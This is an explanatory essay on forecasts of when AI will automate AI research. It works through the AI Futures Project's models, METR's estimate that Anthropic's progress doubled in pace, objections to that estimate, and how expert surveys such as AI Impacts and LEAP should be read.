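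| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Horizon needed for AC | Guess |
| How much easier each doubling gets | Mostly conceptual arguments |
| Research speed with unlimited coders | Guess, with a 90% range from 2 to 201 times |

Two of the guesses strongly affect the date. When Daniel Kokotajlo assumed a constant doubling time and left his other inputs unchanged, AC moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030. The other guess is the required horizon, which he cut from three years to one year in April 2026.

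Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a much simpler version, partly because he doubted that anyone could estimate precisely how much easier the doublings get. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that the share then follows an S-curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. If AI does 99% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 1%, which makes their labour 100 times as productive.

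The middle of Kwa's ranges shows where the date comes from. Start with 37.5% of tasks automated, or odds of 0.6 to 1. Automating 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which are 165 times higher. Kwa's middle value is that effective compute must grow about 17-fold to multiply these odds by 2.7, so the whole way takes roughly a two-million-fold increase. Software was improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, which together make 13-fold:

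ln(2,000,000) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 5.7 years

At a constant pace of progress, this calculation gives autumn 2031, while the median of Kwa's full simulation is 2032. So the help from AI in this model seems to do little more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find and computing power growing more slowly. The date depends more on the conversion from capability to automation. At the two ends of Kwa's range for that conversion, the same calculation gives early 2029 and mid-2034.

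Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His result shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on an accelerating time horizon. But he spent about 15 hours on the model and calls his inputs "basically educated guesses", drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. He also says that testing the model on the past probably isn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The AI Futures Model has the same problem, because there is almost no history for checking the feedback it adds to a simple trend.

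### Anchoring the forecast on uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone to decide how much effective compute an AC needs, because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. It now favoured *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the project extrapolates the amount by which uplift exceeds 1.

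The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version with only three inputs. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months, and the uplift at which AC arrives at 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

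| Change | Doublings | Date for AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 100 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is ten months | 4.25 | March 2030 |

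The required level matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it fivefold, from 20 to 100, delays AC by only a year, whereas Lifland's range for the required time horizon in 2025 covered a factor of more than 10,000. This is a real improvement, and 20 is also easier to interpret than a ten-year horizon. (The full model's median is 32, but the authors think this is slightly too high.)

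The weak point is uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. An earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

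The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

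He argues that employees' optimism doesn't affect the doubling time unless it has grown. That is correct if they exaggerate the amount above 1 by the same factor in every survey. But if the first answer was accurate and the true uplift in April was 1.5, the amount above 1 only doubled in those seven months, and AC would arrive in early 2029 even starting from an uplift of 2 in August. Excitement about a striking new model could plausibly have led employees to overstate the April uplift.

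The full model fits a curve for the automation of coding to both today's uplift and the speed at which uplift is growing. The curve then gives the point where AI can do all the coding. The doubling time shortens as that point approaches, because the last few tasks that need people delay everything else. The model's third anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the anchors, and all of them give uplift the most weight.

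### From the model to the published forecast

The forecasters then adjust the model's output. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for AC, but he published mid-2032, mainly because he thought the model probably had mistakes and limits he didn't know about, and because it didn't treat a shortage of training data as a separate obstacle. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident AC would exist from 2062 to 2085.

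An adjustment of a year and a half is larger than the effect of most of the individual changes to the model. Lifland had some grounds for it, because he had moved the *AI 2027* model's date from December 2028 to 2030 for the same reason and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. But one earlier case is weak evidence for how large the next adjustment should be. By August 2026 his median was January 2030, which was even earlier than the date he had before adding the year and a half.

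In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median as his own, although he felt intuitively that AC couldn't be more than five years away. He widened the range instead, giving a 9% chance that things would go "crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, found the model's 70% for AC by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

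| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 (AC) | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model, with less help from AI before AC |
| April 2026 (AC) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon growth; Kokotajlo's lower requirement |
| August 2026 (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added |

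The AI Futures Project gave Lifland's December median as early 2032 when it published the April revision. The forecasts moved later when the authors corrected their model and earlier when AI improved faster than they had expected. People who take evidence seriously should revise their forecasts in this way. But the revisions also show how unstable the medians are, since Lifland's moved by two years or more in one direction and then the other within 16 months.

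Since August 2026, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The project's earlier documentation implied that the forecasters allowed for slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about the possibility, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The medians in the table therefore aren't strictly comparable. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AC past January 2030 would lower Halstead's 60% to 48%.

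### Do the three anchors confirm one another?

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's inputs gave similar dates for AC whether the forecast was based on time horizons, uplift or revenue. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the agreement surprising and "somewhat encouraging", and it made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head.

The agreement is some evidence for the forecast, because the three measurements have different weaknesses. Employees who exaggerate how much AI helps them don't affect METR's tests, and a price war that cuts revenue doesn't affect uplift. If one of the three had pointed to 2040, that would have been a good reason to doubt the forecast.

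However, the anchors only determine how much effective compute an AC needs. The same simulation then works out when a company will reach that level, with the same growth in computing power and the same help from AI, so all three dates are too early if chip production stalls in 2027. The measurements are also linked, because a better coding model raises time horizons, uplift and revenue together. The same person guesses what value of each corresponds to a milestone nobody has seen. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views, and Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

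Averaging three equally good estimates with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces it by only 11%. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is probably high because the estimates have so much in common.

Another reason for caution is that Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and much of the same evidence, yet their medians for AC were 26 months apart in August 2026. Switching between anchors changed Kokotajlo's date much less than switching to Lifland's judgement would have. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would most like to extend a trend from careful uplift studies repeated every six months. Such studies would replace two of the three guesses in his uplift calculation with measurements.

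## How much should evidence of faster research at Anthropic change the forecast?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had little more than guesses and staff surveys on how much AI was speeding up AI research. On November 5, METR published an estimate for one company, Anthropic. Five days later the project brought its forecasts forward by a year or more.

### What METR measured

METR had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

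The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

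Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would mean 1.9 is too high, while the second would be a reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.4.

A single big jump can also look like faster progress. One jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after, could explain the scores of the public models alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR's scores for unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

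Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

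Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. In its favour, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't simply confirming what it already believed. Anthropic had also reached a similar view on its own. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher. However, Anthropic supplied the data while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly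 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors like fast progress.

### From twice as fast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues translate METR's judgement into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The result is sensitive to both of METR's estimates:

| Overall speed-up | If AI causes 50% of it | If AI causes 80% of it |
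|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

A 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways:

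| Method | Date for SAR | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace but gets no faster |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff can judge their own uplift |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The trend continues, with no extra speed from automation |
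| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | December 2027 | Staff reports are accurate |
| The same | July 2027 | AI automated almost nothing a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Better software alone can keep research accelerating |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 | 1.7 is correct |

The last method takes the thousands of simulation runs from the AI Futures Model, keeps those that match the new estimate and finds their median date. This date is the earliest because the matching runs usually start with better research taste and then allow for further automation. Keeping only the runs that also had a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 gives later dates, because runs that match the estimate alone typically had a larger acceleration at that point.

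The authors concluded that SAR is likely in 2027 and that TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030. His median for SAR would have been no earlier than that, so it has moved at least two years closer in under three months.

The methods give fairly similar dates, but most of them start from the recent record of one company. The straight line, the uplift per index point and the filtered model all give dates that are too early if Anthropic's index overstates the acceleration.

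### Can researchers be ten times faster?

One way to test the 1.7 is to ask how much AI would have to help each researcher for that figure to be right. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a surprisingly large answer. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows through better software and bigger training runs. If software used to provide half of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) and training compute stays on trend, doubling the total requires software to improve

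(2 − 0.5)/0.5 = 3 times as fast

and if software used to provide two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up. Better software in turn takes both researchers and computers for experiments. She assumes that they matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With experiment compute on trend, labour then has to speed up by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10.

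This means ten times the speed at everything, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Cotra stresses that the number could plausibly be much higher or lower, but notes that Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October.

METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and it has good reasons to distrust them. In its early 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may not have got better at judging its effect. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold speed-up, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. The two can differ because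 AI speeds up many tasks that weren't worth doing before.

The same participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The gain from AI therefore rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every seven months. In August, Kokotajlo assumed a doubling time of five months when he calculated a date for Automated Coder. A doubling time of seven months would move that date from May 2028 to early 2029.

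Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a staff survey as evidence that its model could not automate research. METR (2026) replied that the survey was too small and coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Counting output avoids relying on self-reports, but it can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates how much more productive they became. Suppose that coding was half of the job, that the rest got no faster, and that both halves have equal weight in the same square-root formula. Eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Reversing Cotra's steps from 2.8 gives an overall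 acceleration of roughly 1.3 to 1.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is well above what forecasters expected in the summer, but below 1.7.

Karthik Tadepalli, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), suggests that it is better to ask researchers what they would give up to keep their AI than how much faster it makes them. He had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings and used a 7-fold uplift to account for them. He then calculated that a company whose researchers were 7 times faster with AI would rather lose 98% of them than lose the AI. If having 50 times as many researchers makes research only about √50 ≈ 7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Model assumes for coders, then 2% of the researchers, working 7 times as fast with AI, would match the full staff without it. Tadepalli doubts that anyone at Anthropic would make that trade.

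OpenAI did ask its researchers about trades of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumption, the first answer gives an uplift of

1/√0.6 ≈ 1.3

and the second gives about the same. An uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only 1.10 to 1.12 times in the model Tadepalli uses, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

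This is probably the strongest objection to the revised forecast, but the 1.3 figure understates AI's total effect because it compares the newest AI with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, rather than with working without AI. It also comes from another company. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift was higher, though not by much.

Greenblatt had doubted large uplifts as well. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true 4-fold uplift, in which AI helps as much as if everyone worked four times as many hours, was very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He later helped Cotra with the modelling behind her estimate of 10, though he may not accept the estimate. METR's result plainly surprised people who had thought hard about the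 question.

### What else could have sped up the research?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli objects that it did not rule out faster growth in *experiment* compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps researchers no more than before. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased this growth rate, because a company will want to give its researchers more compute as they become more productive.

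Multiplying his two estimates, 1.24 and the roughly 1.11 from AI assistance, gives 1.38, very close to the 1.4 that METR found when it included models from all developers. So if 1.4 is right, fairly ordinary causes explain it. If Anthropic really doubled its pace, those causes leave a further factor of about 1.45 unexplained, and AI would have to be helping researchers a good deal more than OpenAI's survey suggests.

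For a forecast, it matters whether the speed-up comes from software or from chips, even if Anthropic ran the extra experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. AI can improve its own software quickly, but more experiments need more chips, which take money and factories.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he and many others had stopped regarding as a frontier lab because they thought better internal models would keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Its new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks. If AI assistance were the main driver of progress, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind. This is only modest evidence because, as he concedes, DeepMind may still lag on internal models.

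Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's models improved more slowly at its staff's real work than METR's trend predicts, which raises a related doubt about runaway self-improvement. A feedback loop needs AI that gets better at the work researchers actually give it, and AI can improve on an index of well-specified tasks without getting better at that work. But Naam's figures come from OpenAI, and the loop could still be working at Anthropic.

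### What a 4% surprise implies

Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so Kokotajlo's August model could have been sound. It is more likely that the model, METR's estimate or both were flawed.

How much to trust METR's estimate depends on how often METR would report such a figure by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that METR was eight times as likely to reach this conclusion if AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more than if it wasn't. The August model's 4% chance of such a speedup is odds of 1 to 24, and multiplying by eight gives 1 to 3, or 25%. Someone who fully trusted that model should therefore still have thought METR's estimate was probably too high.

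But nobody should have trusted it that much. The 4% came from the spread of the model's inputs, before any allowance for mistakes in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster gave the model a 70% chance of being roughly right, and thought that if it was wrong, the chance of such a large acceleration was 25%. The starting probability would have been

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25% ≈ 10%

and the same evidence from METR raises this to about 48%. A modest allowance for error nearly doubles the final probability.

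If the acceleration is real, the same forecaster's confidence in the August model should fall from 70% to about 27%. This makes the February 2027 date hard to rely on, since it comes from the small fraction of that model's runs that matched the acceleration. In the median matching run, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". Both can be true, because an AI could have good research taste without being able to work independently, but the matching runs may still have reached that speed for the wrong reason.

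Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the inputs and structure of their model, but reached no firm conclusion and call the analysis highly preliminary. The cause affects the forecast date. If coding assistance simply helped more than they had assumed, the gains could level off once experiments become the bottleneck, but the gains could keep growing if AI has begun to choose better experiments.

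A forecaster can account for doubt about whether the acceleration is real by averaging the forecasts for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. The chance that it is real is 48%. If we assume that SAR by the end of 2027 has a 70% chance if the acceleration is real and a 30% chance if it isn't, the overall probability is 0.48 × 70% + 0.52 × 30% ≈ 49%, close to Mowshowitz's "somewhat under 50%". The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that METR's evidence can justify a large revision without making SAR by the end of 2027 much more likely than not.

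### From AI research to all other work

A forecast for TED-AI also has to account for what happens after AI research speeds up. Tadepalli's first objection is that METR studied only the speed of AI research, while people who expect a long wait for superhuman AI usually think the delay will come afterwards. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to learn medicine, management or law as well as the top experts, and might have to collect it slowly in the outside world.

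Lifland and colleagues' forecasts imply that such a delay is unlikely. If "likely" means a 70% chance of SAR in 2027, and TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, then TED-AI must arrive by the end of 2027 in about 71% of the cases where SAR does. If SAR arrives in the summer, that leaves about six months. Someone who accepts the 70% but thinks TED-AI has only a 20% chance of following that quickly should put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 14%. METR's figures don't help in choosing between 14% and 50%, because they don't measure how fast an AI researcher could learn everyone else's job.

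## What do surveys of AI experts measure?

Forecasters use judgement to answer questions that trends and models leave open, such as how quickly an AI that excels at research could learn medicine or law. A survey collects judgements from hundreds or thousands of people, so no one person's guess has much effect on the average. The average is useful only if the respondents know something about when transformative AI will arrive and the question is worded so that their answers reflect what they know.

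### How AI Impacts turns answers into a curve

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 edition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI research venues. Of these around 20,000 people, 2,778 took part.

The response rate was about 15%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that this is typical or high for such a large mailing list, and notes that another big survey of AI researchers got 4%. The team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI wouldn't be more inclined than others to reply.

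*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may still attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. However, AI Impacts found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 16% less likely than average to respond. Those who did respond expected human-level AI earlier, so a more representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. The choice of whom to invite may matter more. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that those at a conference on human-level AI expected automation sooner than the others, and with less uncertainty.

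AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways. In the *fixed-probabilities* form, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* form, they give the chance that it will happen within ten years, twenty years and a longer period. Each respondent gets one form throughout, chosen at random. The fixed-years form tends to produce later dates, although someone with a definite probability curve in mind would report points on the same curve either way.

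Each person's three answers give only three points, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to them. It then averages the curves' heights for each year, and the published date is the year when that average reaches 50%. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the main question produced 1,714 such curves.

These steps involve choices that affect the result. Suppose three respondents give a milestone 90%, 30% and 15% by 2040. Their mean is 45%, but their median is 30%. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the data using medians instead of means. A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks the milestone may never arrive. For dates beyond the last one a respondent considered, the shape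 of the curve determines the probability.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which exists when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not businesses adopt it.

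Since occupations are made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. In every survey, the respondents put it much later:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

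The 2016 dates convert the waiting times in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which were 45 and 122 years.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same views, and the gap must come almost entirely from the questions. Even if a job is more than a list of tasks because somebody has to coordinate them and answer for the result, coordination is also a task, and it's hard to see why it would take another 69 years.

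The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to think about which occupation would be among the last to become automatable, so they probably still had a difficult job in mind when they gave a date for all occupations. The word "every" may also matter. In a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast was 25 years until AI could automate 90% of human tasks, and 50 years for 99%. Someone who reads "every task" as "nearly every task" could therefore give a forecast half as long.

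The most likely explanation is that most respondents have no settled date in mind. The survey takes about 15 minutes, so they have to work out an answer quickly from whatever the wording brings to mind. "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore a fair report of their answer to one question, but they would probably give a different date if the question were worded in another reasonable way. Adamczewski also found that people reported the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL result, so the public mostly hears the earlier date. He prefers to combine the two results.

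In a rough calculation, giving the HLMI and FAOL questions equal weight lowers the chance of arrival by 2047 from 50% to about 33%. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. Drawing straight lines from these points to the 50% dates gives FAOL about a 15% chance by 2047, which is averaged with HLMI's 50%. For 2031, the same method gives 18% for HLMI and less than 10% for FAOL, so neither wording comes close to supporting a 50% forecast for that year.

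The surveys may be better at showing how opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and for FAOL from 142 years to 93. Both fell by roughly 35%, although the forecast dates were decades apart. However, AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

### The newest survey

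AI Impacts last surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the expected dates had moved earlier again.

Even the newest survey describes opinions that are almost two years old. When the respondents answered, the best AI systems had a time horizon of at most an hour, compared with 27 hours in November 2026. Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI solving a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the month the survey came out.

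### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts and members of the public every month. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel began with 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also recruited 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who were selected for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

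Surveying the same people more than once makes it easier to tell whether their views have changed. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest, and changes in the panel's membership can't explain them.

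In wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. It did not ask directly when AGI will exist. A vote of the panelists settles the question without anyone having to test an AI in every occupation.

But panelists then have to forecast how the panel will vote as well as how the technology will develop. The vote may come years after the AI, especially since the definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and people can argue for a long time about the last few. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so for later dates panelists have to imagine how such a panel would vote.

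The definition is also slightly unclear. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the event as the first year a commercial AI system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires more skill than the definition in the main text, but it doesn't require success in every occupation or limit the cost.

The answers suggest that most panelists don't think a long time horizon is enough for AGI. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, two decades before the panel's median date for AGI. Superforecasters expected this by 2028 and AGI, if it arrives this century, in 2047. Someone who extends METR's trend to a one-year horizon and calls that AGI gets a much earlier date, mainly because they have a different view of what AGI requires.

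### When a vote share looks like a probability

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute about what the panelists had forecast. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists estimated what percentage of LEAP members would say in December 2030 that each scenario was the closest to reality.

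The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected that "closest to reality" doesn't mean the scenario has happened, since the world might match only some of the description. The reader also pointed out that a forecast of a vote share isn't a probability. A candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

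Experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so see almost no chance that a majority will. Another might see a 46% chance that just over half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. The second expert's average forecast is also about 23%. Without more information, nobody can tell which expert is closer to what the panel believed.

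The blogger titotal, who had earlier found the bug in the *AI 2027* model, agreed with the criticism and published a longer explanation. In the institute's corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in wave 8 doesn't have this problem, because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

### From 2050 to 2057

The experts' median forecast of 2050 assumes that a majority will agree AGI exists before 2100, an outcome the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median must be later.

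Let G(t) be the chance of agreement by year t, given that it comes before 2100. The overall chance is

F(t) = 0.8 × G(t)

For F to reach 50%, G has to reach 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the 50% that G reaches in 2050 and the 75% it reaches in 2065. A straight line between those dates gives

2050 + ½ × 15 ≈ 2057

A smoother curve would move the median by only a year or so. Changing the 80% overall chance would move it more, to 2053 if the chance were 90% and to 2063 if it were 70%. Superforecasters also gave 80%. If their answers were spread out like the experts', their conditional median of 2047 would become an overall median of about 2054.

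This conversion would be exact for one person who gave all these answers. For a panel it is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Consider a panel of three:

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it arrives by then | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2070 | Early 2070s |
| B | 80% | 2040 | Late 2040s |
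| C | 40% | 2050 | After 2100 |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. Combining them would again give about 2057. But the median of the three panelists' own overall dates is in the early 2070s. If A and C swapped their conditional dates, that median would be in the early 2050s. The institute could avoid the problem by converting each person's answers to an overall date before taking the median.

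The overall date of about 2057 is ten years later than the 2023 survey's HLMI date of 2047. This is surprising because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and its panelists answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress in AI. The two surveys asked different people, and requiring a majority vote may make the date somewhat later. The wording may also explain some of the difference, because LEAP's definition refers to every occupation, and AI Impacts found that asking about occupations can make the date decades later.

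### Does building AI help people forecast it?

AI researchers know which problems current systems have and how people are trying to fix them, and some have used models that the public hasn't seen. This knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next few years. Todd found that AI experts have recently forecast more accurately than superforecasters and the public, although they too underestimated the pace of progress.

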